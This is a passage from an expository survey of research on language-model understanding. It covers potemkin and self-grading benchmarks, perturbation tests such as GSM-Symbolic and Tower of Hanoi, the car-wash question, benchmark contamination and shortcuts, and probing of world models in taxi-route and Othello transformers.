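| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| Qwen2-VL | 0.13 | 0.82 |
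| Overall | 0.22 | 0.62 |

The overall incoherence score means that models contradicted themselves on about 11% of their examples. Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that potemkins come from incoherence as well as from misunderstood concepts. This conclusion fits GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which contradicted themselves on nearly a third of their examples, much better than DeepSeek-R1. R1 contradicted itself on only 2%, yet it misclassified 24% of the benchmark examples and failed 39% of the generation exercises. The tasks aren't equally hard, since a model that writes its own examples can stick to textbook cases. But R1 may also have consistently misunderstood some concepts, which this measure can't detect.

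Writing and judging are different tasks for a language model, so we should expect some incoherence between them. *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (2026) defines a consistent model as one that gives a non-zero probability to exactly the answers it would judge valid. This standard is demanding because a model usually writes by sampling from many possible words, so even a small probability of "soft" means the word will sometimes appear. When the model judges the rhyme afterwards, it only has to consider one pair of words.

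Models may also explain the ABAB rhyme scheme better than they apply it because explanations of it are common in training data, while no existing text supplies the right word for a new poem. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-4 had to decipher a simple code. It succeeded 51% of the time when the solution was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely one. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, do much better, but the likelihood of the answer still affects their accuracy. Based on results like these and the rhyme example, the book concludes that models have some real understanding of how to use language, but that it is uneven and depends on the statistics of the training data.

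### What the lower bound covers

Mancoridis and colleagues present the self-grading rate as a lower bound. When the model rejects its own answer, it has made a mistake either in answering, if the answer was wrong, or in grading, if the answer was right. When the model accepts a wrong answer, it makes a mistake that the procedure doesn't count, so the true number of mistakes is at least as high as the number counted.

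In one of their examples, Claude wrote a question about two people at a family reunion, where one person's father's grandfather and the other's mother's grandfather were brothers. It correctly answered that they are third cousins. The children of two brothers are first cousins, the grandchildren are second cousins and the great-grandchildren are third cousins. When Claude graded this answer, it marked it wrong.

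The argument is sound for mistakes, but it doesn't justify 0.62 as a minimum error rate, because that figure is double the 31% of verdicts the models got wrong. A mistake could also come from a slip or a vague question rather than from misunderstanding the concept. The grading instructions were also strict, requiring the model to accept an answer only if it was completely correct, including the reasoning.

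The modified answers make the rate even harder to interpret, because the model has to find an error it was told to make subtle. A model that accepted every answer would be right about all the unmodified ones and wrong about all the modified ones, for a rate of 1. Gemini's rate of 0.86 could therefore mean that it grades leniently.

This could also explain a puzzle raised in a LessWrong post, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*. Reasoning models had low incoherence scores but no clear advantage in self-grading. For example, o3-mini scored 0.03 on incoherence and 0.66 on self-grading. If reasoning models' errors are harder to spot, their answers are also harder to grade. The published averages combine the two kinds of answer, so they can't confirm this.

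### Is a definition a fair keystone?

The LessWrong post's main objection is that people also memorise definitions they can't apply. If so, a definition isn't a keystone even for people, and a model that defines a concept and then misuses it may be like a student who crammed for an exam. The post adds that the researchers give no way to prove that a set of questions is a keystone.

One of the game theory exercises shows how large the gap between defining and applying can be. In a mixed-strategy Nash equilibrium, each player chooses at random with certain probabilities, and neither can gain by changing them. The model had to invent a game in which a player takes the first action with a given probability, such as 0.3. For this to be an equilibrium in a game with two actions each, Player 2 must do equally well with either action when Player 1 mixes this way:

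0.3a + 0.7c = 0.3b + 0.7d

Here a and c are Player 2's payoffs from one action, and b and d are those from the other. One solution is a = 8, b = 1, c = 2 and d = 5, which makes both sides equal 3.8. Player 1's probability depends on Player 2's payoffs, and a student who can recite the definition could easily get this backwards. Player 1's payoffs must satisfy a similar condition.

Mancoridis and colleagues anticipated the objection that a correct definition alone is weak evidence of understanding. In a simulation, they also required several correct classifications, then checked whether the model got ten more right. This raised the success rate only modestly. Even a model that is right 95% of the time on each independent question would get all ten right only about 60% of the time. Still, if a model either fully understood a concept or didn't, a few correct classifications should have been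 a good sign that it would get the rest right.

To show that the tasks weren't too hard for people, the researchers offer selected examples of mistakes that people who understood the concept wouldn't make. The rhyme example is convincing, but the game theory exercise isn't. The researchers didn't give the same tasks to people who had defined the concepts correctly, so the results can't establish how much of the 28% or 40% error rate is peculiar to models.

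The LessWrong post also criticises the doubling, which does make the classification results look worse at a glance. But its "corrected" table halves all three columns, although the researchers doubled only the first. The error rate for generating and editing was 40%, twice the figure in the post's table.

For some concepts, even a correct definition may leave it unclear which cases fit. In *The Counterexample Game* (2026), models proposed definitions, challenged them with counterexamples and revised them over many rounds. Some definitions kept the same main ideas, while others changed considerably, probably in part because some concepts are harder to define. "A seemingly contradictory but true statement" is a reasonable definition of a paradox, but people who accept it could still disagree about whether a particular statement is one.

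### Consistency in other language tests

Researchers found similar inconsistencies before anyone called them potemkins. Porada (2025), in *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding*, studied coreference, in which several expressions refer to the same thing, as "Robert" and "he" do in "Robert woke up at 9 a.m. before he went to school". Language models did well on the standard benchmarks, but when the context changed slightly, they often failed in ways a person wouldn't.

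Working out who "he" is often depends on judging which events are plausible, so Porada tested that judgement separately. Models judged the same event described in more general and more specific terms. Someone who finds it plausible that a kid likes marmalade, for example, should also find it plausible that a child likes a kind of food. The models' judgements were inconsistent.

The models were older ones, such as RoBERTa and Llama 3.1, and the tests also have faults. The datasets use different definitions of coreference, and the same models rank in different orders on some of them. This is an exception to Hardt's observation that rankings usually carry over from one benchmark to another. A model can look inconsistent across two datasets partly because their creators disagree about the right answers.

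### Newer models

As of November 2026, nobody appears to have published a rerun of the potemkin benchmark on models released in 2026. The potemkin rates of current models are therefore unknown, and the 2025 figures shouldn't be used as estimates of them.

*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) comes closest to a replication. It tested ten models, the newest from late 2025. The models had to produce something that met a condition, then judge whether it did. In one test, they rewrote a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became the right answer. Models sometimes did this successfully but then chose a different option when answering the new question.

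The 491 concepts came from exam and professional questions and included Bayes' rule and heart attacks. Agreement scores are adjusted for guessing:

adjusted agreement = (agreement − chance) / (1 − chance)

Perfect agreement scores 1 and guessing scores 0. Here are the results for three of the tests:

| Model | Own example | Own non-example | Own list of examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.70 |
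| GPT-5.1 | 0.96 | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.42 |
| All ten models | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.60 |

If chance is one half, GPT-5's adjusted agreement of 0.91 corresponds to an incoherence score of 0.09. GPT-5 therefore did far better on examples and non-examples than GPT-4o, which scored 0.64 in 2025, though the two were tested on different concepts. The newer GPT-5.2 wasn't clearly better than GPT-5. Standard errors for single models are as high as 0.19, so the table is better evidence that the problem persisted into late 2025 than that any one model was best.

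Consistency was also a poor guide to correctness. Mancoridis and Hitzig found that the more consistent models more often repeated clinical mistakes that doctors had confirmed, even after the researchers controlled for benchmark performance. The comparison covered only ten models, so it is weak evidence about causes, but it fits the case of DeepSeek-R1, which rarely contradicted itself and was still often wrong.

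Some more recent models do very well when the prompt states the definition they have to apply. This task is easier than the potemkin benchmark in one respect, because the model doesn't have to recall the definition. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, used 1,244 questions that give a familiar word a new meaning. GPT-6 Astra followed the new meaning on 99.8% of them and GPT-5.6 Terra on 95.0%, but DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did so on only 63.0%. The GPT results show that a model can apply a definition even when it conflicts with ordinary usage.

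Real documents are harder. One contract defines "Trademarks" as only the names in an attached list, and the question is whether a distributor must report a similar name that isn't on it. GPT-5.6 Terra answered correctly only when given the definition. Across the contract questions, supplying the definition fixed only about half of the errors. Some of the remaining errors may be faults in the answer key, which a model drafted. Two other models checked 20 of the key's contract answers against the sources, and only 13 had the support of both.

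Wu and Xiao also repeated their questions, which helps separate slips from consistent misreadings. Without definitions, DeepSeek V4 Flash got 229 of 761 questions about an invented vocabulary wrong. They asked each question ten more times, and for 93 of the 229 the model gave the same wrong answer every time. The potemkin benchmark's generation task had only one response per model and concept, so it can't show whether GPT-4o would usually have written "soft" or did so by chance.

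## Familiar problems with the wording or numbers changed

The potemkin benchmark tests whether a model that can state a rule can also use it. Perturbation studies start instead from problems that a model already solves. Researchers keep the rule, change the surface of the problem, and compare accuracy before and after. Here is a school arithmetic problem in three versions:

- **Original.** A baker fills 4 trays with 12 rolls each and sells 30 rolls. How many are left?
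- **New numbers.** A baker fills 7 trays with 15 rolls each and sells 48 rolls. How many are left?
- **Irrelevant clause.** A baker fills 4 trays with 12 rolls each and sells 30 rolls. Five of the rolls are slightly smaller than the others. How many are left?

Each version requires multiplying the trays by the rolls and subtracting the sales, which gives 18, 57 and 18. A model that had memorised the original might fail on the new numbers, and one that had learned to use every number in a problem would also subtract the five small rolls and answer 13.

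Accuracy can also fall for reasons other than a missing rule. Multiplying 7 by 15 is harder than multiplying 4 by 12, so a few more errors would be unsurprising. If the extra clause described five burnt rolls, a reader could reasonably leave them out of the count.

### From school arithmetic to the Tower of Hanoi

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple made this method well known with *GSM-Symbolic* (2024). They turned 100 GSM8K school problems into templates and filled them with new names and numbers. Most models did somewhat worse on the new versions. Accuracy fell far more, by up to 65%, when they added a single clause that looked relevant but wasn't. Contamination could explain the drop with new numbers, because GSM8K had been public since 2021. It can't easily explain the drop from the extra clause, since a memorised answer would still be correct.

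In June 2025 Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, also at Apple, published *The Illusion of Thinking*. They tested reasoning models on puzzles that get longer while the rules stay the same. One was the Tower of Hanoi, a stack of disks on one of three pegs. The player has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. To move n disks, the player moves the top n − 1 out of the way, moves the largest, and then moves the other n − 1 on top of it:

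M(n) = 2 × M(n − 1) + 1

One disk takes one move, so M(n) = 2ⁿ − 1. Three disks take 7 moves, and 10 disks take 1,023.

The models solved small towers, but their accuracy dropped to zero on large ones, even when the prompt included a method for solving the puzzle.

In a reply called *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Alex Lawsen, who listed the model Claude Opus as his co-author, pointed out two flaws in the tests. First, models had to write out every move, and the lists for tall towers exceed their output limits. When Lawsen instead asked for a program that prints the moves for 15 disks, the models he tried did well. Second, River Crossing, a puzzle about ferrying pairs of people under rules about who may stay together, has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three, so every attempt at those versions counted as a failure.

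Output limits explain only part of the collapse on the Tower of Hanoi. A move takes roughly ten tokens, so the 1,023 moves for 10 disks need about 10,000 tokens, and the Apple team allowed 64,000. A solution for 13 disks takes 8,191 moves and would exceed the limit, but the models failed with fewer disks.

Small errors also add up. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time will complete all 1,023 moves without a mistake only 36% of the time. At 99% per move, it will almost never finish. A model can therefore fail on a tall tower even if it understands the rule well.

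Later tests partly support both sides. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues let models solve the tower in stages, which eases the output limit, but the models still struggled at around eight disks. When River Crossing puzzles had solutions, the models solved ones with more than 100 pairs. Meyerson and colleagues then reported in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) that their system had solved a 20-disk tower, which takes 1,048,575 moves. The system used separate model calls for each move and chose the move by a vote among them. The prompt supplied the strategy, so the result is evidence that models can follow a rule dependably with enough checking, but not that they can discover it.

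### Rewording and impossible premises

*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) uses the 100 problems on which GSM-Symbolic is based. A language model generated altered versions of these problems, and four models from 2024 and 2025 answered the 4,473 versions that passed automatic checks. The scores below are percentages, and every row after the first gives more weight to problems whose text changed more.

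| Change | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini | Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.0 | 94.3 | 89.3 | 72.3 |
| Rewording | 96.5 | 91.7 | 86.7 | 68.5 |
| Misspellings and other noise | 98.9 | 93.5 | 85.3 | 47.2 |
| Irrelevant sentences | 96.6 | 94.7 | 68.3 | 72.9 |
| Conflicting instructions | 87.1 | 74.0 | 69.2 | 56.1 |

Rewording lowered every model's score by less than four points. Adding irrelevant sentences, which had greatly reduced scores in 2024, caused a serious drop only for GPT-4o mini. Scores for the newer OpenAI and Google models barely changed, so sensitivity to distractions is evidently not a fixed feature of language models.

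Golsefid also made some problems unanswerable, and the right response was to point this out. Models scored 0.92 to 0.95 out of 1 at noticing missing information. But o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini scored only 0.07 to 0.08 on problems with an impossible premise, such as the baker problem would have if each tray held minus 12 rolls. They mostly did the arithmetic and returned a number.

The prompt's request for a final number may have discouraged objections, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the same models did object to missing information. Oddly, Phi-4-mini, the weakest at arithmetic, scored 0.47 on impossible premises. GPT-4o mini graded these responses, and Golsefid acknowledges that its grades still need to be checked against human grades.

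Newer models share this weakness. For *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,145 requests that can't work, such as lighting a lighter 50 metres under water, and added numbers that could prompt a calculation. Claude Opus 4.7 pointed out the problem and declined to produce a plan in 54.8% of cases, and GPT-5.5 did so in 45.5%. The researchers selected requests that a strong model had failed on, so these results don't show how often models fail in everyday use.

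Many failures occurred even though the model had identified the problem. GLM-5.1, a Chinese model, identified the request as impossible but went along with it anyway in 44.0% of cases. When Wu and colleagues asked models about the relevant facts without the surrounding task, the models usually answered correctly. GPT-4o's rhyme mistake followed the same pattern.

### Programs with new inputs

Computer programs suit this kind of test because running them gives the right answer. In *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026) used CRUXEval, a public benchmark in which a model has to predict the output of a short Python function for a given input. They generated ten new inputs for each of 684 functions. In separate tests, they kept the original input and either rewrote the code without changing what it does or gave its variables unrelated names.

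| Accuracy (%) | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5 Nano | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original inputs | 99.1 | 96.8 | 99.1 |
| New inputs | 79.6 | 96.6 | 99.4 |
| Functions with every input right | 56.1 | 82.8 | 97.2 |
| Rewritten code | 76.4 | 87.9 | 95.8 |
| Renamed variables | 75.8 | 93.9 | 98.4 |

Gemini 3 Pro's score hardly changed, but GPT-5.2's fell by about 20 points with new inputs and 23 with altered code. GPT-5.2 also scored lower than GPT-5 Nano, a much smaller and older model, on every altered version.

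GPT-5.2's mistakes were concentrated in certain functions. If each prediction had an independent 79.6% chance of being right, the model would get all ten right on only about 10% of functions. It actually did so on 56.1%, and on the rest it missed nearly half of the new inputs.

Spiess and colleagues then repeated the test with a prompt that told the models to track data types and consider that the program might crash. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 99.1% to 76.2% on the original inputs and fell less, to 76.0%, on the new inputs, leaving almost no gap between the two.

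Contamination would explain this well. GPT-5.2 may have been trained on the original questions together with the standard prompt, and recalled the answers only when both appeared together. If so, its real accuracy was always below 80%. The new prompt also made the model predict crashes that didn't happen, but only in about 4% of the cases it had previously got right, which is too few to account for a 23-point fall.

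Spiess and colleagues tested each model with its default settings, which many developers also use. By default, OpenAI's programming interface runs GPT-5.2 without step-by-step reasoning but runs GPT-5 Nano with it. This difference could explain why the smaller model did better, though the researchers suggest that GPT-5 Nano was less prone to overfitting. Either way, the test didn't measure how well GPT-5.2 performs with reasoning switched on.

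Some inputs made the program crash, and the models' failures to predict these crashes came mostly from an unclear prompt. The standard prompt asks for an output value and doesn't mention errors. With that prompt, GPT-5.2 correctly predicted the error only 14.8% of the time, and Gemini 3 Pro 48.6%. When the prompt mentioned that programs can raise errors and gave an example, the figures rose to 80.6% and 98.2%.

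### Renamed actions and reworded exams

Planning problems allow an even stricter comparison, because researchers can change every name while leaving the problem logically identical. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) gave Qwen 2.5-72B, an open model from 2024, 40 block-stacking problems with the rules written out, then replaced the names of actions and conditions with meaningless ones. The model solved 27 problems with the original names and 16 with every name replaced. A program checked each plan by simulating it. With so few problems, the true success rates could be from 52% to 80% before the change and from 26% to 55% after it.

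GPT-5 also did worse on disguised block-stacking problems, while the planning program LAMA did not, so the words must have helped both language models somewhat. They would help people too, since "stack" is easier to keep track of than a string of random letters. The drops therefore rule out purely formal planning, but they don't show that the models lacked the rules.

Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, ran a similar test on 100 multiple-choice MMLU questions. GPT-4o wrote a paraphrase of each question and an indirect version that described the main people or things instead of naming them. Six models averaged 61.5% on the originals, 56.4% on the paraphrases and 54.5% on the indirect versions.

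These averages are unreliable. The breakdown by subject gives 66.0% for the originals, which would make the drop to the indirect versions 11.5 points instead of 7.0. GPT-4o improved by 8.9 points on the paraphrases it had written, while Qwen3-235B lost 13.5. DeepSeek-R1 scored 29.2% on the originals, barely above the 25% expected from guessing, which more likely reflects a fault in collecting its answers than a lack of knowledge. An indirect description also adds the step of working out what it refers to. In law, which had one of the two largest drops, a small change in wording can alter the right answer.

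Reddy and Karmakar attribute the drops to contamination. They searched the web for 513 MMLU questions and, for 13.8% of them, found substantial parts of the question together with its answer. This shows that those questions were available online, but not that any model trained on them. They also estimate how much contamination raised scores by multiplying accuracy, contamination rate and a fixed factor of 0.4, so the estimate is closer to an assumption than a measurement.

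The other method hid a word from the question, or one of the wrong options, and asked the model to restore it. On average, the models' responses counted as signs of memorisation for 72.5% of questions. But a good reader can often guess a missing word from the rest of the sentence. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, measured this effect on sentence-pair tests. Qwen3.8-27B restored 43% to 70% of hidden words when the same word could appear elsewhere in the question, but only 23% to 35% when it couldn't. Exact reconstruction of wrong options, which averaged 14.2% in Reddy and Karmakar's test, is better evidence of memorisation, because it is hard to work out the precise wording of a wrong option from the correct answer.

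### Walking or driving to the car wash

The car-wash question, which leaves unstated that the car has to be at the car wash, began as a post on the social network Mastodon on 15 February 2026. According to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026), a user called Kevin asked Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral the question, and all four told him to walk.

Within days, the software company Opper had tried the question on 53 models. Wunderlich reports in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* that 11 gave the right answer, "drive", on a single run. When each model was run ten more times, only five were right every time and 33 were never right. GPT-5 was right in seven of its ten runs. The question isn't trivial for people either, since 71.5% of 10,000 people chose "drive" when they had to pick between driving and walking.

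Some models gave the right answer for reasons unrelated to getting the car there. Perplexity's Sonar Pro recommended driving because walking burns calories, and it claimed that producing the food to replace them would pollute more than a 50-metre drive.

The instructions around a question can change whether a model answers it correctly. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly answered "drive" in 20 of 20 runs when it had only a structured reasoning prompt. When that prompt was part of a longer set of instructions, the model answered correctly in 6 of 20 runs with one set and in none with another.

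A model that says "drive" may also simply favour the more cautious option. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, tested for this by removing the hidden condition. Someone who only wants to buy a gift card at the car wash should walk, so a model that still recommends driving wasn't responding to the need for the car. The researchers wrote 100 such pairs about everyday choices, usually changing only a word or two, and kept only pairs on which people largely agreed. They calculated:

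selectivity = P(cautious option, condition present) − P(cautious option, condition absent)

A model that always picks the cautious option gets every question right when the condition is present, but its selectivity is 0. Ten models answered each version seven times. Here are four of them, with the human raters for comparison:

| | Cautious option, condition present | Cautious option, condition absent | Selectivity |
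|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| People | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.87 |

The best models scored close to people, though the human score is somewhat inflated because the same people's ratings were also used to choose which pairs to keep. All ten models scored higher on the questions with the condition than on the full pairs. Claude Opus 4.6 had a perfect score on those questions but ranked fourth on selectivity.

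The original kind of question, in which something had to be at the destination, remained the hardest. The ten models chose correctly 73% of the time on these questions, compared with 92% to 100% for other hidden conditions. GPT-5.4 scored 47%. On a question about whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car, the average was 46%.

Li and colleagues also measured how distance affected the choice in seven open models. A model that understood that the car had to be at the car wash would recommend driving at any distance. Six of the seven favoured driving only beyond a certain distance, which ranged from 200 metres to 3 kilometres depending on the model. The need for the car pushed these models towards driving, but over short distances it didn't outweigh the usual advice to walk. The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, always favoured driving, but its preference also grew with distance.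 It answered correctly because it had only a weak preference for walking to begin with.

Results for current models are patchy. Li and colleagues tested model versions from July 2026, and the newest from OpenAI and Anthropic were GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which both companies have since replaced. *I Want to Wash My Car*, an undated later poll of 35 models by Opper, found that 22 answered walk and 12 answered drive. In another Opper poll, 15 of 29 models answered drive, but the two polls covered sets of models too different to show a trend. The car-wash question is also now so famous that a model may have learned its answer directly, which makes the tyre question more informative.

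### When a stable score is misleading

A drop in accuracy doesn't prove that a model lacks the rule. In November 2026, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested whether a stable score proves that a model has it, by removing words that a reader should need. In their tests, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or neither. Guessing gets a third of these right, so they measured how much of a model's above-chance accuracy remained after the words were removed, using the same correction for guessing as the corrected mirage score.

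Researchers removed every noun from MNLI, a widely used set of questions about whether one sentence follows from another. Without nouns, "The man sold his car" becomes "The sold his", and a person could hardly say what follows from it. Yet the systems that answered directly kept 36% to 72% of their above-chance accuracy. On ANLI, for which people wrote questions that strong models would get wrong, the same systems kept only 14% to 29%.

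One explanation is that models had memorised MNLI. The researchers could partly check this with OLMo 3, an open model whose developers publish their training data. They searched the training data of an earlier version and found the first sentence of 21% of the MNLI questions, compared with about 72% for the first two rounds of ANLI. If memorisation protected scores, ANLI should have held up better. Questions whose text appeared in the data also held up no better than the others when changed.

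The more likely cause is a shortcut. The people who wrote MNLI's contradictions often used words such as "not" and "never", which remain after the nouns are removed. A simple classifier that saw only the second sentence got 54.3% of the questions right.

To separate the two explanations, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis built new questions from text that appeared on Wikipedia after 1 September 2026, too late for any of the models to have trained on it. Two other language models wrote the second sentences, either in MNLI's style or without its best-known cues, and volunteers checked the labels. With nouns removed, all eight language models kept more of their accuracy on the MNLI-style questions (50% to 75%) than on the others (37% to 57%). When the researchers instead left only nouns and verbs, which removes words such as "not", all seven models tested this way kept less of their accuracy on the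 MNLI-style questions (42% to 59%) than on the others (62% to 74%). Most of the new questions had only one checker, so the size of the difference is less certain than its direction.

A score can also stay high for a more legitimate reason, such as prior knowledge. On BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions that come with passages of evidence, models kept 64% to 89% of their above-chance performance after the researchers removed the passages, probably because they already knew many of the answers.

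Every model got at least 93% right on the new questions without the usual cues when all the words were in place. So the models can evidently work out what follows from a sentence when there is no obvious shortcut. On MNLI, the inference and the shortcut often lead to the same answer, so we can't tell from a high score which one a model used.

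## Predicting routes and orbits without the rule behind them

Outsiders can rarely inspect a large language model's training data, so some researchers train a model on data from a small world whose rules they know completely, such as a street map or a simulated solar system. They can then check whether the model has learned a world model, an internal representation of the states and rules of what it predicts.

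### Testing a model for a street map

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa, Chen and colleagues trained transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, on taxi routes through Manhattan. Each route gave a starting junction, a destination and a list of turns written as compass directions. The training data included no map of the 4,580 junctions and 9,846 streets, and the models learned only to predict the next turn.

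The start and end points came from real taxi rides, but the team generated the routes. One model was trained on shortest paths, another on shortest paths with street lengths altered to imitate traffic, and a third on random walks through the city.

All three models looked excellent at first. Nearly 100% of the turns they predicted were legal, and the shortest-path model found the shortest possible route for 97% of new pairs of junctions.

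But legal moves can be weak evidence. Imagine a version of Connect 4 with seven columns, each 1,000 disks high, in which players drop disks until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions, even though it keeps no record of the board.

Vafa and colleagues therefore designed a test that checks further ahead. Suppose a city block has two-way streets on all four sides, with junction A at the north-west corner, B at the north-east, C at the south-west and D at the south-east.

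- **Same place.** "East, south" and "south, east" both lead from A to D. From D, a taxi can continue "north, west" but can't go east, whichever way it came. A model with a correct map must allow the same continuations after both routes.
- **Different places.** "East" leads from A to B, while "south" leads to C. A taxi can go west from B but not from C, so the model must allow different continuations.

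In symbols, q(s) is the taxi's position and destination after route s, and L(s) is the set of continuations that the model allows. A correct model satisfies:

q(s₁) = q(s₂) if and only if L(s₁) = L(s₂)

To run the same-place test, the team sampled 30 continuations from the model after one route, using only turns to which the model gave a probability above 1%. The pair of routes failed if the model gave any of those turns a probability of 1% or less after the other route.

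| Training routes | Legal next turns | Same-place score | Share of real differences found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | about 100% | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Shortest paths with traffic | about 100% | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | about 100% | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The same-place test is strict, since half of the pairs would fail if each continuation independently had a 2.3% chance of containing an exception. The random-walk model's score of 0.50 is therefore compatible with fairly rare errors, but the other two scores are much harder to explain that way.

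The team also drew the map implied by each model's routes. Their program added a nonexistent street only when a route made an illegal turn. Even the random-walk model's map had flyovers and streets that pointed the wrong way. When the team inserted random errors into correct routes at the same rate as the model's, the resulting map looked much closer to the real one.

The weakness showed when the team forced detours by replacing some of the models' turns with random legal ones, always leaving a possible way to the destination. When each turn had a 1% chance of being replaced, the share of valid routes from the shortest-path model fell from 99% to 69%. Its training routes averaged about 40 turns, so roughly a third of routes would have had a detour at that rate. This suggests that one detour was usually enough to ruin a route. The random-walk model still produced 97% valid routes with half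 of its turns replaced, and 74% with three-quarters replaced. Its training data included taxis in many odd places, while the shortest-path model's data had no taxis that had left the shortest path.

### The board inside an Othello model

These tests evaluate a model by its output. Researchers can also look for a world model in its activations, the numbers the network computes as it runs.

The best-known example involves Othello, a game in which players place discs on an 8 by 8 board and flip any opposing discs they trap. The legal moves depend on the colours of the discs already on the board. For *Emergent World Representations* (2022), researchers trained a small transformer called Othello-GPT on lists of moves, without showing it a board. They then trained a probe, a separate small classifier, to identify the contents of each square from the model's activations, and it was highly accurate.

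A probe shows that information is present, but not that the model uses it. The researchers therefore altered the activations to encode a different board. The model's predicted moves changed to match, as *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains. This is good evidence that the model's record of the board helps determine its moves.

The first probes had to be fairly complex, because simple linear ones, which only take weighted sums of the activations, gave poor results. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that this was because the model records squares as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. Linear probes worked well once the researchers looked for that. A probe can therefore fail because researchers describe the world differently from the way the model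 encodes it.

The finding has held up in other models. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reported that linear probes worked even on a version with only one layer. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) trained seven types of language model on the game, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, and reported evidence that they represent the board internally.

Training data matters here too. When Vafa and colleagues applied their same-place test to two Othello models from the 2022 study, the one trained on artificial games scored 0.98 and the one trained on championship games scored 0.00. When each move had a 1% chance of being replaced by a random legal one, the championship model completed 66% of games legally, compared with 99% for the model trained on artificial games. Good players avoid bad moves, so championship games probably show too few kinds of position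 to teach the rules fully.

### A good map and a lost taxi

In *World Modeling in Transformers* (September 2026), Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas examined the taxi models by probing and altering their activations. They concluded that the random-walk model contains a highly faithful map of Manhattan after all.

Each junction has its own pattern in the activations, and for 99.6% of junctions the researchers could identify it with at least 90% accuracy. Given a junction's pattern and a legal turn, a probe predicted the next junction with 89.2% accuracy on junctions left out of its training.

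The model uses these patterns to choose turns. In one test, the researchers replaced the pattern for the taxi's position with the pattern for another junction, from which the destination lay in a different direction. In 93% of 200 cases, the model then chose the turn that was correct from the new junction. It never chose that turn without the change, and chose it in only 8% of cases when the researchers inserted a random junction's pattern instead.

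They also found a part of the activations that encodes the direction of the destination, which they call a goal compass. When they set it to north or south, the taxi headed that way. When they removed it, the taxi still made legal turns but had great trouble reaching distant destinations. The model therefore has something like a navigation algorithm that tracks the taxi's position, finds the legal turns there and favours those that lead towards the destination.

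The model makes illegal turns because its patterns for more than 4,500 junctions share a small part of the activations and overlap. On unfamiliar rides, the signal for the taxi's true position can become weaker than the interference from other junctions. The model may then choose a turn that is legal at another junction but not at the taxi's. The signal was especially weak when the taxi had made at least 60 moves and was still at least 20 moves from its destination. Such situations made up 0.1% of the training data but 5.4% of the positions in one of the tests.

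This also changes what the same-place score means. Beckmann and colleagues examined 94 pairs of routes that had failed the test, and in every pair the model had encoded the correct shared junction after both routes. The failures came later, during long and unusual continuations. When the researchers kept the routes the same but moved the destination further away, the score fell from 0.983 to 0.167.

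As a final check, they strengthened the correct junction's pattern after every move. The share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and the same-place score rose from 0.52 to 0.69. These gains support their explanation, though nearly a third of the pairs still failed.

Too little training was also part of the problem. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) trained an ordinary transformer on six passes through the random walks instead of one. Its same-place score was 0.65, and 85% of its routes were valid when three-quarters of the turns were replaced. Also training the model to predict its own next internal state raised these figures to 0.71 and 95%. The reconstructed map still had some false streets, but they were sparse and mostly local.

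The shortest-path model is a different matter, as Beckmann and colleagues' comparison makes clear:

| | Shortest paths | Random walks |
|---|---|---|
| Junctions identified with at least 90% accuracy | 12.7% | 99.6% |
| Next junction identified correctly | 23.5% | 89.2% |
| Junctions with exactly the right legal turns | 18.1% | 99.4% |
| Rides between random junctions with no illegal turn | 71.7% | 91.5% |
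| Success with deliberately awkward detours | 0.0% | 63.1% |

The shortest-path model does seem to lack most of the map. The original study's probe identified the taxi's junction 91% of the time in this model, but that figure averages over rides, so busy junctions count more than rarely visited ones.

Even so, the shortest-path model has a working goal compass. When the researchers set the compass's direction, the taxi followed it with a typical error of 26 degrees, compared with 18 for the random-walk model. The shortest-path model therefore has a partial world model, which represents direction fairly well but individual places poorly. A visitor can get around in a similar way by walking towards a visible tower, but this can fail when a street is closed.

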